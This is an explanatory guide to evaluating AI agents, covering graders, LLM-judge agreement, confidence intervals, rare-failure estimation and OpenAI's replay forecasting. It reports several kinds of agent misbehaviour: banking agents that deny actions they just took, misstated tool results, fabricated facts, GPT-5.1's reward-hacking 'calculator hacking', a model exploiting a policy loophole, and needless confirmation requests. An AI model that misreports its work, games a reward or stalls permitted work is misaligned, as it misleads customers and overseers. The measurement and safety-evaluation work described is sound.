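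An agent can also misinform a customer about what it has done. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents and found 287 conversations in which they broke a conduct rule. In 26% of these, two model judges agreed that the agent had denied doing what it had just done. Typically, it processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired. The customer's scripted follow-up assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of the denials. Still, a grader can catch this fault only by comparing the agent's message with the database.

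A developer can decide whether to require a step by asking whether skipping it would be a fault even if everything else went well. By this test, a shop would require its agent to check the customer's identity, but not to read the refund policy before opening the order.

### A grader for "this came broken, sort it out"

Suppose the shop has given its agent a tool for sending replacements. The customer is logged in and has one order, a lunch box (£18) and a mug (£9), delivered four days ago. A simulated user plays the customer. It is told that the lunch box is cracked, that either a refund or a replacement is fine, and that it should name the item only if asked.

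The shop could grade each run with five yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there exactly one new record, either an £18 refund to the original card or a replacement lunch box, with everything else unchanged? | Code | Final database |
| Did the agent open only this customer's records? | Code | Tool calls |
| Did the customer agree to the refund or replacement before the agent issued it? | Model judge | Messages and tool calls, in order |
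| Does what the agent said about the refund or replacement match the records? | Model judge | Agent's messages and final database |
| Did the agent promise only what the shop's rules allow? | Model judge | Agent's messages and the rules |

A run passes only if every answer is yes. An agent that asks which item broke, offers a choice, refunds £18 and tells the customer would pass. One that immediately refunds the whole £27 order would fail the database check, even if the customer was pleased. An agent that sends a replacement and says "it'll be with you on Friday" would pass both code checks but fail the last question if the shop's rules don't guarantee a delivery day.

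Each judge answers one question and sees only the evidence for it. The guide at hamel.dev recommends this because a judge that looks for many kinds of error at once is harder to align with human reviewers, and irrelevant context can make it less accurate. The guide also recommends yes-or-no answers over a five-point scale, since people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4. Anthropic suggests partial credit for an agent that completes part of a task. The shop can do this by reporting the pass rate for each question beside the overall pass rate.

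Each judge should also be able to answer "cannot tell", an option Anthropic recommends to discourage invented answers. For example, the agent might say that the replacement has already left the warehouse, which a judge without dispatch records can't check. A member of staff can then settle the question. The shop shouldn't drop these runs from its results, because they may well contain more failures than the rest.

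### People change their criteria as they read

The shop's staff will probably want to revise these questions once they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues asked nine people who built products with language models to write checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any answer containing something that wasn't a proper noun, but later required only that most items be proper nouns.

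Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Their study was small, and its task was far simpler than an agent's work, but longer and vaguer tasks seem likely to cause more drift. The hamel.dev guide, which Shankar co-wrote, now advises reading some examples before writing a detailed rubric.

For the broken lunch box, a staff member might at first fail any agent that doesn't offer a choice between a refund and a replacement. After reading 20 conversations, she might decide that "sort it out" gives the agent permission to choose. This could be a better criterion, or she could be getting used to what the agent does. Either way, the shop should regrade the earlier runs under the new rule. Otherwise, a new version of the agent could look better because staff graded it more leniently.

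### How well judges agree with people

Several studies from 2026 compared how model judges and people graded agent transcripts. Many report *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 1 when the two always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. If people pass 90% of runs, a judge that passes every run agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

Judges often agree closely with humans when the questions are specific. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 phone-agent transcripts, with a kappa of 0.89. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored individual agent steps and reached a kappa of 0.85 with human experts, compared with 0.87 among the experts. Agreement was slightly lower on whether an agent had sufficiently verified its results, which is more open to interpretation.

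When a question is vague, judges can show almost no agreement with a human grader. *The Harness Is the Model* also asked its judges whether banking agents had misled customers about the status of a request. Their kappa with a human grader was at most 0.09, and the paper doesn't interpret those results. The shop's question, whether the agent's statements match the records, should work better than asking whether the agent was "misleading".

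*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons. Nine graduate students labelled 931 phone-agent transcripts as successes or failures, with two to four students grading each one. Pairs of graders agreed 88.4% of the time. The students settled the final labels by discussion, and the best LLM judge matched those labels 90.9% of the time. That judge used a simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots from the run, and more elaborate methods were no better. Showing only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model.

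These results look much better than Advani's, probably because the judges could see the phone's screen and didn't have to rely on the agent's account. Advani also chose an especially difficult comparison, of real successes with failures that the agent had presented as successes.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *iOSWorld* (2026), larger judge models agreed with people no better than smaller ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected too many good runs. Wang and colleagues found that one judge model tended to be too strict and another too lenient. Using several judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the grading instructions without using human labels. This made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

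Some agreement figures are also inflated. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge given notes on what each case required, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

A judge can also detect a fault that its rubric has no category for. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge scored only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's tone and personalized its service. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the customer's basket or the confirmation of an order, and filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The automatic check that could block a release didn't use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the rubric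 and the software around the judge more than the judge's ability to detect faults.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

To find out how far it can trust a judge, the shop needs runs that its staff have graded without seeing the judge's answers. The hamel.dev guide suggests 100 to 200 such runs for each kind of failure. A small share can go into the judge's instructions as examples. The developer uses about half of the rest to improve those instructions and saves the other half for one final test. If the developer tested the judge on runs already used to tune it, they might overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

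*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) set standards in advance for choosing a judge to detect agents' lies. Each candidate needed a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of its accusations. It had to meet both standards on 30 development cases and again on 30 new ones. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified.

The final test gives two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad runs that it rejects. (The hamel.dev guide treats a failure as the "positive" result, so its "true positive rate" is what this formula calls specificity.) The judge's observed pass rate combines good runs it correctly passed with bad runs it wrongly passed:

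observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the shop's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The estimated share of good runs is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 727 would be good and 273 bad. The judge would pass about 691 of the good runs and 109 of the bad ones, 800 in total.

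The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If the shop measured them on 100 good and 100 bad runs, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 82% for the true rate. Staff could get a narrower interval, about 67% to 79%, by grading 200 random runs themselves and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, for comparisons of chatbot replies, using the human labels directly would have done at least as well as any judge they tested. If the shop's judge were better at catching failures, with a specificity of 0.95, the same 200 labels would narrow the margin to about 5 points either way.

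The formula assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge does better than chance, which means its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the sum is close to 1. A check that passes everything, as the ordering agent's release check did, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The formula then divides by zero, and no other calculation could recover the agent's true failure rate from the check's results.

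The formula is also accurate only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled runs and the new ones. The share of good runs can differ between the two sets, so the shop can label equal numbers of good and bad runs. But a new version of the agent may change how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the new version still succeeds 73% of the time but describes its failures more confidently, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The observed pass rate rises from 80% to 85%. Using the old specificity, the formula gives 83%, so the shop would see a 10-point improvement that didn't exist. Because confident language easily swayed Advani's judges, the shop should label some new runs whenever it changes the model.

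### When the grader is wrong

Faulty grading can hide real differences between models. In one τ²-bench test, an airline customer wants to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids. The policy does allow cabin upgrades, and customers in higher cabins can change their flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights. The grader failed the run because the expected answer was a refusal.

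Anthropic has described this behavior in different ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", while the model's system card says that it exploited a loophole against the policy's apparent intent. The solution was better for the customer, but the airline might reasonably object. Because the written policy didn't settle the matter, the test didn't fairly measure whether the model followed it. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic stated explicitly that the policy ruled out every route to changing the flights.

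Anthropic also corrected several other faults in the airline tests. On the corrected version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%, up from about 70% for both. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was repairing a test of its own models, though it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's maintainers. Independent researchers found similar problems in the older τ-bench. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, dropping those with faults such as wrong answers, answers that contradicted the policy and ambiguous instructions.

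Anthropic reports another case, in which METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, found tasks whose instructions were to reach a certain score but whose graders required agents to exceed it. As a result, models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

Faulty grading explains only part of Claude Opus 4.5's improvement on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that ran the tests, switching to the Claude Code harness raised the score from 42% to 78%. Fixing the tests then raised it to 95%. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that was impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

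To allow for variation between runs, the benchmark's creators ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within the range they would expect from the results. This sensible precaution caused some of the grading errors, because when all three results were identical, even a tiny rounding difference made an answer count as wrong. Grading errors attracted little attention when the best agents scored about 20%, but they accounted for most of the remaining failures once an agent could do nearly all the tasks. The team concluded that people need to check the last unsolved tasks by hand.

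The shop should also have people check some passing runs, because reviewing failures alone can only correct a score upwards. According to the same post, τ-bench had counted empty responses as successes.

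## How many test prompts are enough?

The number of test prompts needed depends on what the developer wants to know. Twenty can reveal a large improvement, but detecting a difference of three percentage points between two versions may take a thousand or more. To show by counting alone that an agent does something harmful less than once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations with no incidents. Even a huge test suite gives the wrong failure rate if its mix of requests doesn't match real use.

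### Testing in proportion to use

Long before language models, John Musa, a pioneer of software reliability engineering, recommended testing a program according to its *operational profile*, which lists what users do with it and how often.

Suppose 90% of the messages to the shop's agent are questions about where an order is, and the agent fails on 1% of them. The other 10% are refund requests, and it fails on 20% of those. In real use, the agent then fails on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of messages. A test suite with 100 prompts of each kind would produce about 21 failures in 200 runs, or 10.5%.

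The shop can still use this suite if it weights the two failure rates by 0.9 and 0.1, just as it would weight resolved and unresolved requests, which gives 2.9% again. Including so many refund requests also makes the estimate of their failure rate more precise. If the shop chose 200 prompts in proportion to use, only 20 would be refund requests, and that estimate would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way instead of 8. If refunds rise to 15% of messages after Christmas, the shop can calculate the new overall failure rate, 3.85%, without running any more tests. But weighting can't correct for refund prompts that are easier or harder than the ones customers send.

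A suite made only of past failures can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out every request that the old agent handled correctly, and a new version may fail on some of those. Rerunning past failures can also make an unchanged agent look better. If the agent has a 20% chance of failing on any refund request, and the shop collects 100 requests on which it failed, the same agent will pass about 80 of them the second time. The shop should therefore run both the old and new versions on these requests. Past failures are still useful for finding bugs.

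### How precise is a pass rate?

Even with the right mix, a pass rate depends partly on which prompts happened to be in the suite. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test cases as a random sample from a much larger population of possible ones. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model solves 55% of the 132 tasks in Meta's Harvest benchmark, the margin of error is about 8.5 points, so its success rate on all such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 46.5% to 63.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The margin accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for an unrepresentative suite or a judge's errors.

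The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but several prompts from one customer usually aren't. A customer who writes confusingly about one order will probably write confusingly about the next. Suppose the shop has 200 prompts, four from each of 50 customers, and the agent passes 55%. The formula gives a margin of 7 points. If the agent always passed or failed all four of a customer's prompts, the suite would contain only 50 independent observations, and the margin would be 14 points. Real suites fall in between. On a reading test that asked many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups roughly tripled the standard error, on which the margin is based.

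Several messages from one session have the same problem, as do paraphrases of one prompt. One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. That paper also cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

Repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent, but they remove some noise. In one of Miller's examples, the prompts range evenly from impossible to trivial. Running each of 100 prompts four times is then as precise as running 200 different prompts once each. Running 400 different prompts once each would be more precise still, with the same number of runs as the 100 repeated prompts. Repeats are mainly worthwhile when writing a test case costs much more than running it, as it usually does for agents.

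### Comparing two versions

A developer comparing two versions can use fewer prompts if both versions attempt the same ones. Suppose the shop's old agent passes 150 of 200 prompts and the new one passes 160. If they had attempted different prompts, the 5-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 8 points and could easily be luck.

If the shop runs both agents on the same 200 prompts, it can count the prompts where their results differ. If the new agent passes 12 that the old one failed and fails 2 that the old one passed, its pass rate is 5 points higher. The margin of error shrinks to 3.6 points, so this is good evidence of a real improvement. This *paired comparison* works because mostly the same prompts are hard for both agents, and that shared difficulty cancels out. It helps less when the results differ often. If the new agent passed 30 prompts that the old one failed and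 failed 20 that the old one passed, the improvement would still be 5 points, but the margin would be 7.

Miller also shows how to choose the number of prompts in advance. In his example, a developer needs 969 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. He suggests that new test suites contain at least 1,000. But the example assumes that a version's score on a prompt never varies between runs. If scores vary as much as in his example of repeated runs, the same formula gives about 3,900 prompts with one run each. The shop's agents disagreed on only 7% of prompts, and at that rate about 600 would be enough. A small pilot to measure how often two versions disagree is therefore a better guide than any standard number.

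The risk of a false alarm also grows with every version tested. If the shop makes ten independent comparisons between equally good versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analyzing such tests, corrects for all the comparisons made, including any the developer doesn't report.

### One success or success every time?

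A developer who runs each case several times can measure how often the agent succeeds at least once, or how often it succeeds every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of passing each run. Over three runs, its chance of passing all of them is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

Those figures apply to a single case. A suite with an average pass rate of 75% can behave very differently:

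| Suite | Average pass rate | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes every case 75% of the time | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| The agent always passes three-quarters of the cases and never passes the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The developer therefore has to calculate these measures for each case and then average them. In the first suite, the agent can do every task but is unreliable, while in the second it lacks some ability, so trying again won't help.

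Measuring whether an agent succeeds at least once makes sense for a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works. Anthropic recommends measuring whether the agent succeeds every time if it deals with customers, who expect consistent behavior. The shop should still use the average pass rate to estimate how many customers the agent will help, because most customers will make a request only once.

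For harmful behavior, the "at least once" measure can be more alarming, because a malicious user can keep trying. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next word. When it answered each one 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

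### What zero failures can show

If an agent passes every test, the formula for the confidence interval gives a margin of zero, which is obviously wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* conversations without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

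(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

If a developer tests 100,000 conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. A product with a million conversations a day could produce 30 failures daily at that rate. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6 in 100,000.

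A test that finds no failures can also leave it unclear whether a safety measure worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to avoid a particular security flaw when writing code. A test of 2,000 runs typically found no such flaws, either before or after training. Both failure rates were probably below 0.15%, but the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It had, but confirming this by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs.

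Measuring a rare rate precisely is even harder. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size would take about 10 million runs, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, which the next section covers, also loses precision when behaviors are rare enough, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out.

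### Sampling risky prompts on purpose

Testing mostly risky prompts, then correcting for how rare they are in real use, reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks the shop's agent to send a refund to somebody else's card, and the agent wrongly agrees 2% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about one such request and probably no failures, while a set of 1,000 such requests would produce about 20 failures. Multiplying the 2% failure rate by the requests' frequency of 1/1,000 gives 2 failures per 100,000 messages. Statisticians call this extension of the earlier weighting *importance sampling*.

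But the result covers only the risky kind of prompt that the shop thought of. If the shop also ran 1,000 ordinary messages without a failure, then by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 150 times the 2 in 100,000 it had just measured. That figure is a good estimate of the total only if the shop has other reasons to believe that ordinary messages almost never cause this failure.

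Kim and colleagues used a program to find risky prompts among school math problems, built from templates in which the names and numbers could vary. The program tried random versions, shifted towards the values that had caused failures, and repeated this several times. It then weighted each failure by how likely that version was under the original random choice. In one template, a single number accounted for 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures, and random testing needed 156 times as many runs as this method. With another model and template, it needed only about four times as many. The method could also distinguish between two models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same template, whose failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%.

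Customers' messages don't come from a template with known probabilities, so the shop would have to sort them into kinds and count each kind in its logs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches for the rarest triggering inputs often find none, which produces an estimate of zero. Their alternative estimates the probability from a model's internal activity, but they tested it only on very small models. They also argue that the best method depends on which errors do more harm. A developer worried about catastrophes may prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability.

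Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If one answer in ten is unusually long, and one in ten of those is extremely long, then one answer in 100 is extremely long. The program can concentrate on the prompts that produced the unusually long answers. With as few as 200 test runs, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. But they made their prompts by converting random numbers into strings of words, and they say the probabilities don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

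### Making the model riskier

A developer can also keep the prompt fixed and alter the model. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer runs than repeated sampling, and 500 runs were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

Their results also show why a rate measured on one prompt is weak evidence about real use. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a request for help spreading xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the request without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance rose to 19%.

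Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small Qwen model with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests and extended the trend back to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs to distinguish prompts that had produced at least one failure in 100,000 runs from prompts that had produced none. Distinguishing these two groups is easier than accurately estimating each prompt's failure rate.

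A commenter on their post raised a good objection. Suppose the original model's usual insult is "buffoon" and the unsafe version's is "numbskull". Blending in the unsafe version makes only "numbskull" more common, so the trend would miss most of the original model's insults.

Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety training until failures become common, so they don't need a separate unsafe model. They use about 1,000 graded runs to estimate the failure rate at that point and how quickly it falls as they restore the training. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured rates, some of which were as low as about 1 in 100,000. The tests involved short pieces of code and models with 8 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy for agents that take many steps is unknown.

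### Extrapolating from near misses

The methods above estimate how often a known kind of failure happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to predict how likely the worst prompt after release will be to produce a harmful behavior. The researchers estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the behavior, even if it never did. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. These scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line predicts the highest score among many more prompts.

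Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A tenfold error may change a safety decision, but a forecast this rough is still far better than none.

The forecast assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but it may be wrong even if they do. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They predicted the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. One explanation is that a test set can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes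 a model misbehave, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts after release will include about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to predict. This improved the forecasts but didn't make them exact.

Most of these methods require access to a model's internal activity or its word probabilities, so they suit the company that trains the model better than a shop that rents it. The shop can still test the risky requests it knows about, count how often customers send them, and report an upper limit on the failure rate for everything else. A cap on refunds would limit the damage from failures the shop can't measure.

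## Can replaying past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A developer whose product already has users can estimate a new model's failure rates by taking a representative sample of what people wrote to the current model, having the new model answer, and counting the bad replies. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*, and it doesn't require guessing which requests are risky. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared the method's forecasts with what later happened in ChatGPT. The method predicted the direction of large changes well, but for exact rates it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

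### How a replay works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated search then looks through the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a model judge counts the known kinds. The share of replies with a particular fault is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is public, the researchers run the same judge on its real conversations to check the forecast.

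Suppose the shop replays its trial conversations in this way and picks one of Marta's messages, perhaps her request about the cracked lunch box or her objection after the agent refunded the wrong one. The developer had to cut that objection from the earlier test case, but a forecast can include it as long as the new agent's customers object about as often as the old agent's did.

The shop wouldn't have to write a correct answer for every conversation, because the judge looks for faults such as false claims. It also wouldn't need a simulated customer, because the agent writes only one reply. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

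### Forecasting which way a rate will move

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to improve its models with their data. It left out business accounts, the API and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models.

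The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviors for each model after GPT-5. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts when deciding whether to launch a model, but they cover only nine of the 20 behaviors. With three new models, that gave 27 changes on which to compare the methods. To predict whether a behavior would become more or less common, the researchers replayed conversations with both the old and new models and compared the two rates, so an error that affected both equally would cancel out.

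Thirteen of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Three of the six errors from Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the forecast each time was no change. In real use, extremist replies rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The replays' only error was predicting a decrease in sexual content from GPT-5.2, when the rate actually rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

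For the 14 smaller changes, the replays were right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. A developer can't know before release which changes will turn out to be large, so the 12 out of 13 figure overstates how reliable the replays would be in practice. But the developer can see how large a change the replays forecast, and when they forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold, they got the direction right in 10 of 12 cases. That still makes them a useful warning, and they don't require a special set of prompts for each behavior.

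### Forecasting the rate itself

Across the 20 behaviors and three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast can correlate well, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

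OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. For GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change would have had about the same median error.

The median conceals some very good forecasts and some very bad ones. These are three of each, in cases per 100,000 replies:

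| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
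| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance how they would decide whether the replays beat the no-change assumption. For each behavior, they scored a forecast rate *p* against the *K* cases found in *N* real replies:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score means the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The replays scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but their average score was slightly worse, so they failed the main registered test.

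The formula gives common behaviors much more weight. Forecasting fabricated facts (the fourth row of the table) 2.5 times too low hurt the replays' score about 40 times as much as forecasting extremist content 3.5 times too low. The replays would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, but much further behind if lies about tools, which they forecast very accurately, were excluded. A result that depends so heavily on single behaviors is weak evidence for either side. The judge for fabricated facts is also a problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its later system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the model) that this judge is less precise.

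The replays predicted rates more accurately than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine steadier behaviors. The no-change assumption was bound to do badly on the first group, however, because those behaviors were chosen for their changed rates.

### Which forecasts came before the results?

Nine of the 13 large changes in the direction test came from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were already in use when their forecasts were made. The other four came from GPT-5.4, and the replays correctly predicted the direction of all four.

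For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The team then found two mistakes that had favored the replays. One was a programming error that weakened the comparison with Challenging Prompts. The other was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

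The table shows how often each set of forecasts had the better score. The *p*-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the results | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
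| After correcting the two mistakes | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

When OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, it could have used only the forecasts of 6 March, which didn't convincingly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, because the team made them before seeing the answers. The corrected advantage over Challenging Prompts is weaker evidence, and Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation. OpenAI's shorter account says only that the GPT-5.4 predictions were "pre-registered", which a reader could easily take to mean that the team fixed them all before release.

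### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model write different things, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. To separate the two errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.2, as in the forecast, and again on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Because the second replay used prompts from GPT-5.4's own users, they attributed its remaining error to the environment. They measured the effect of the prompts as the difference between the two replays. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

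The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this.

The correction may not have been enough. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, so that the prompts couldn't cause the error. The median error was still a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to plausibly be due to chance. A developer can run this check before release, because it already knows how the current model behaves. If the shop's replay of its current agent finds half as many wrong refunds as its real records contain, the shop should fix the replay before trusting a forecast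 for the new agent.

Rates also drift while a model is in use, and for the median behavior they varied more during one model's use than from one model to the next. OpenAI had sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but the researchers now think the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those periods.

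### Finding misbehavior nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaved as though it had run a web search. OpenAI considers this *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training by doing something its developers didn't want. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

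When researchers later replayed GPT-5's conversations using GPT-5.1, their automated search found calculator hacking, even though GPT-5's replies contained no examples of it to copy. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the behavior was fairly common and OpenAI already knew about it.

Replaying past conversations can also reveal a behavior without correctly predicting how common it will be in a later model. The forecast suggested that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common. A team that believed the forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

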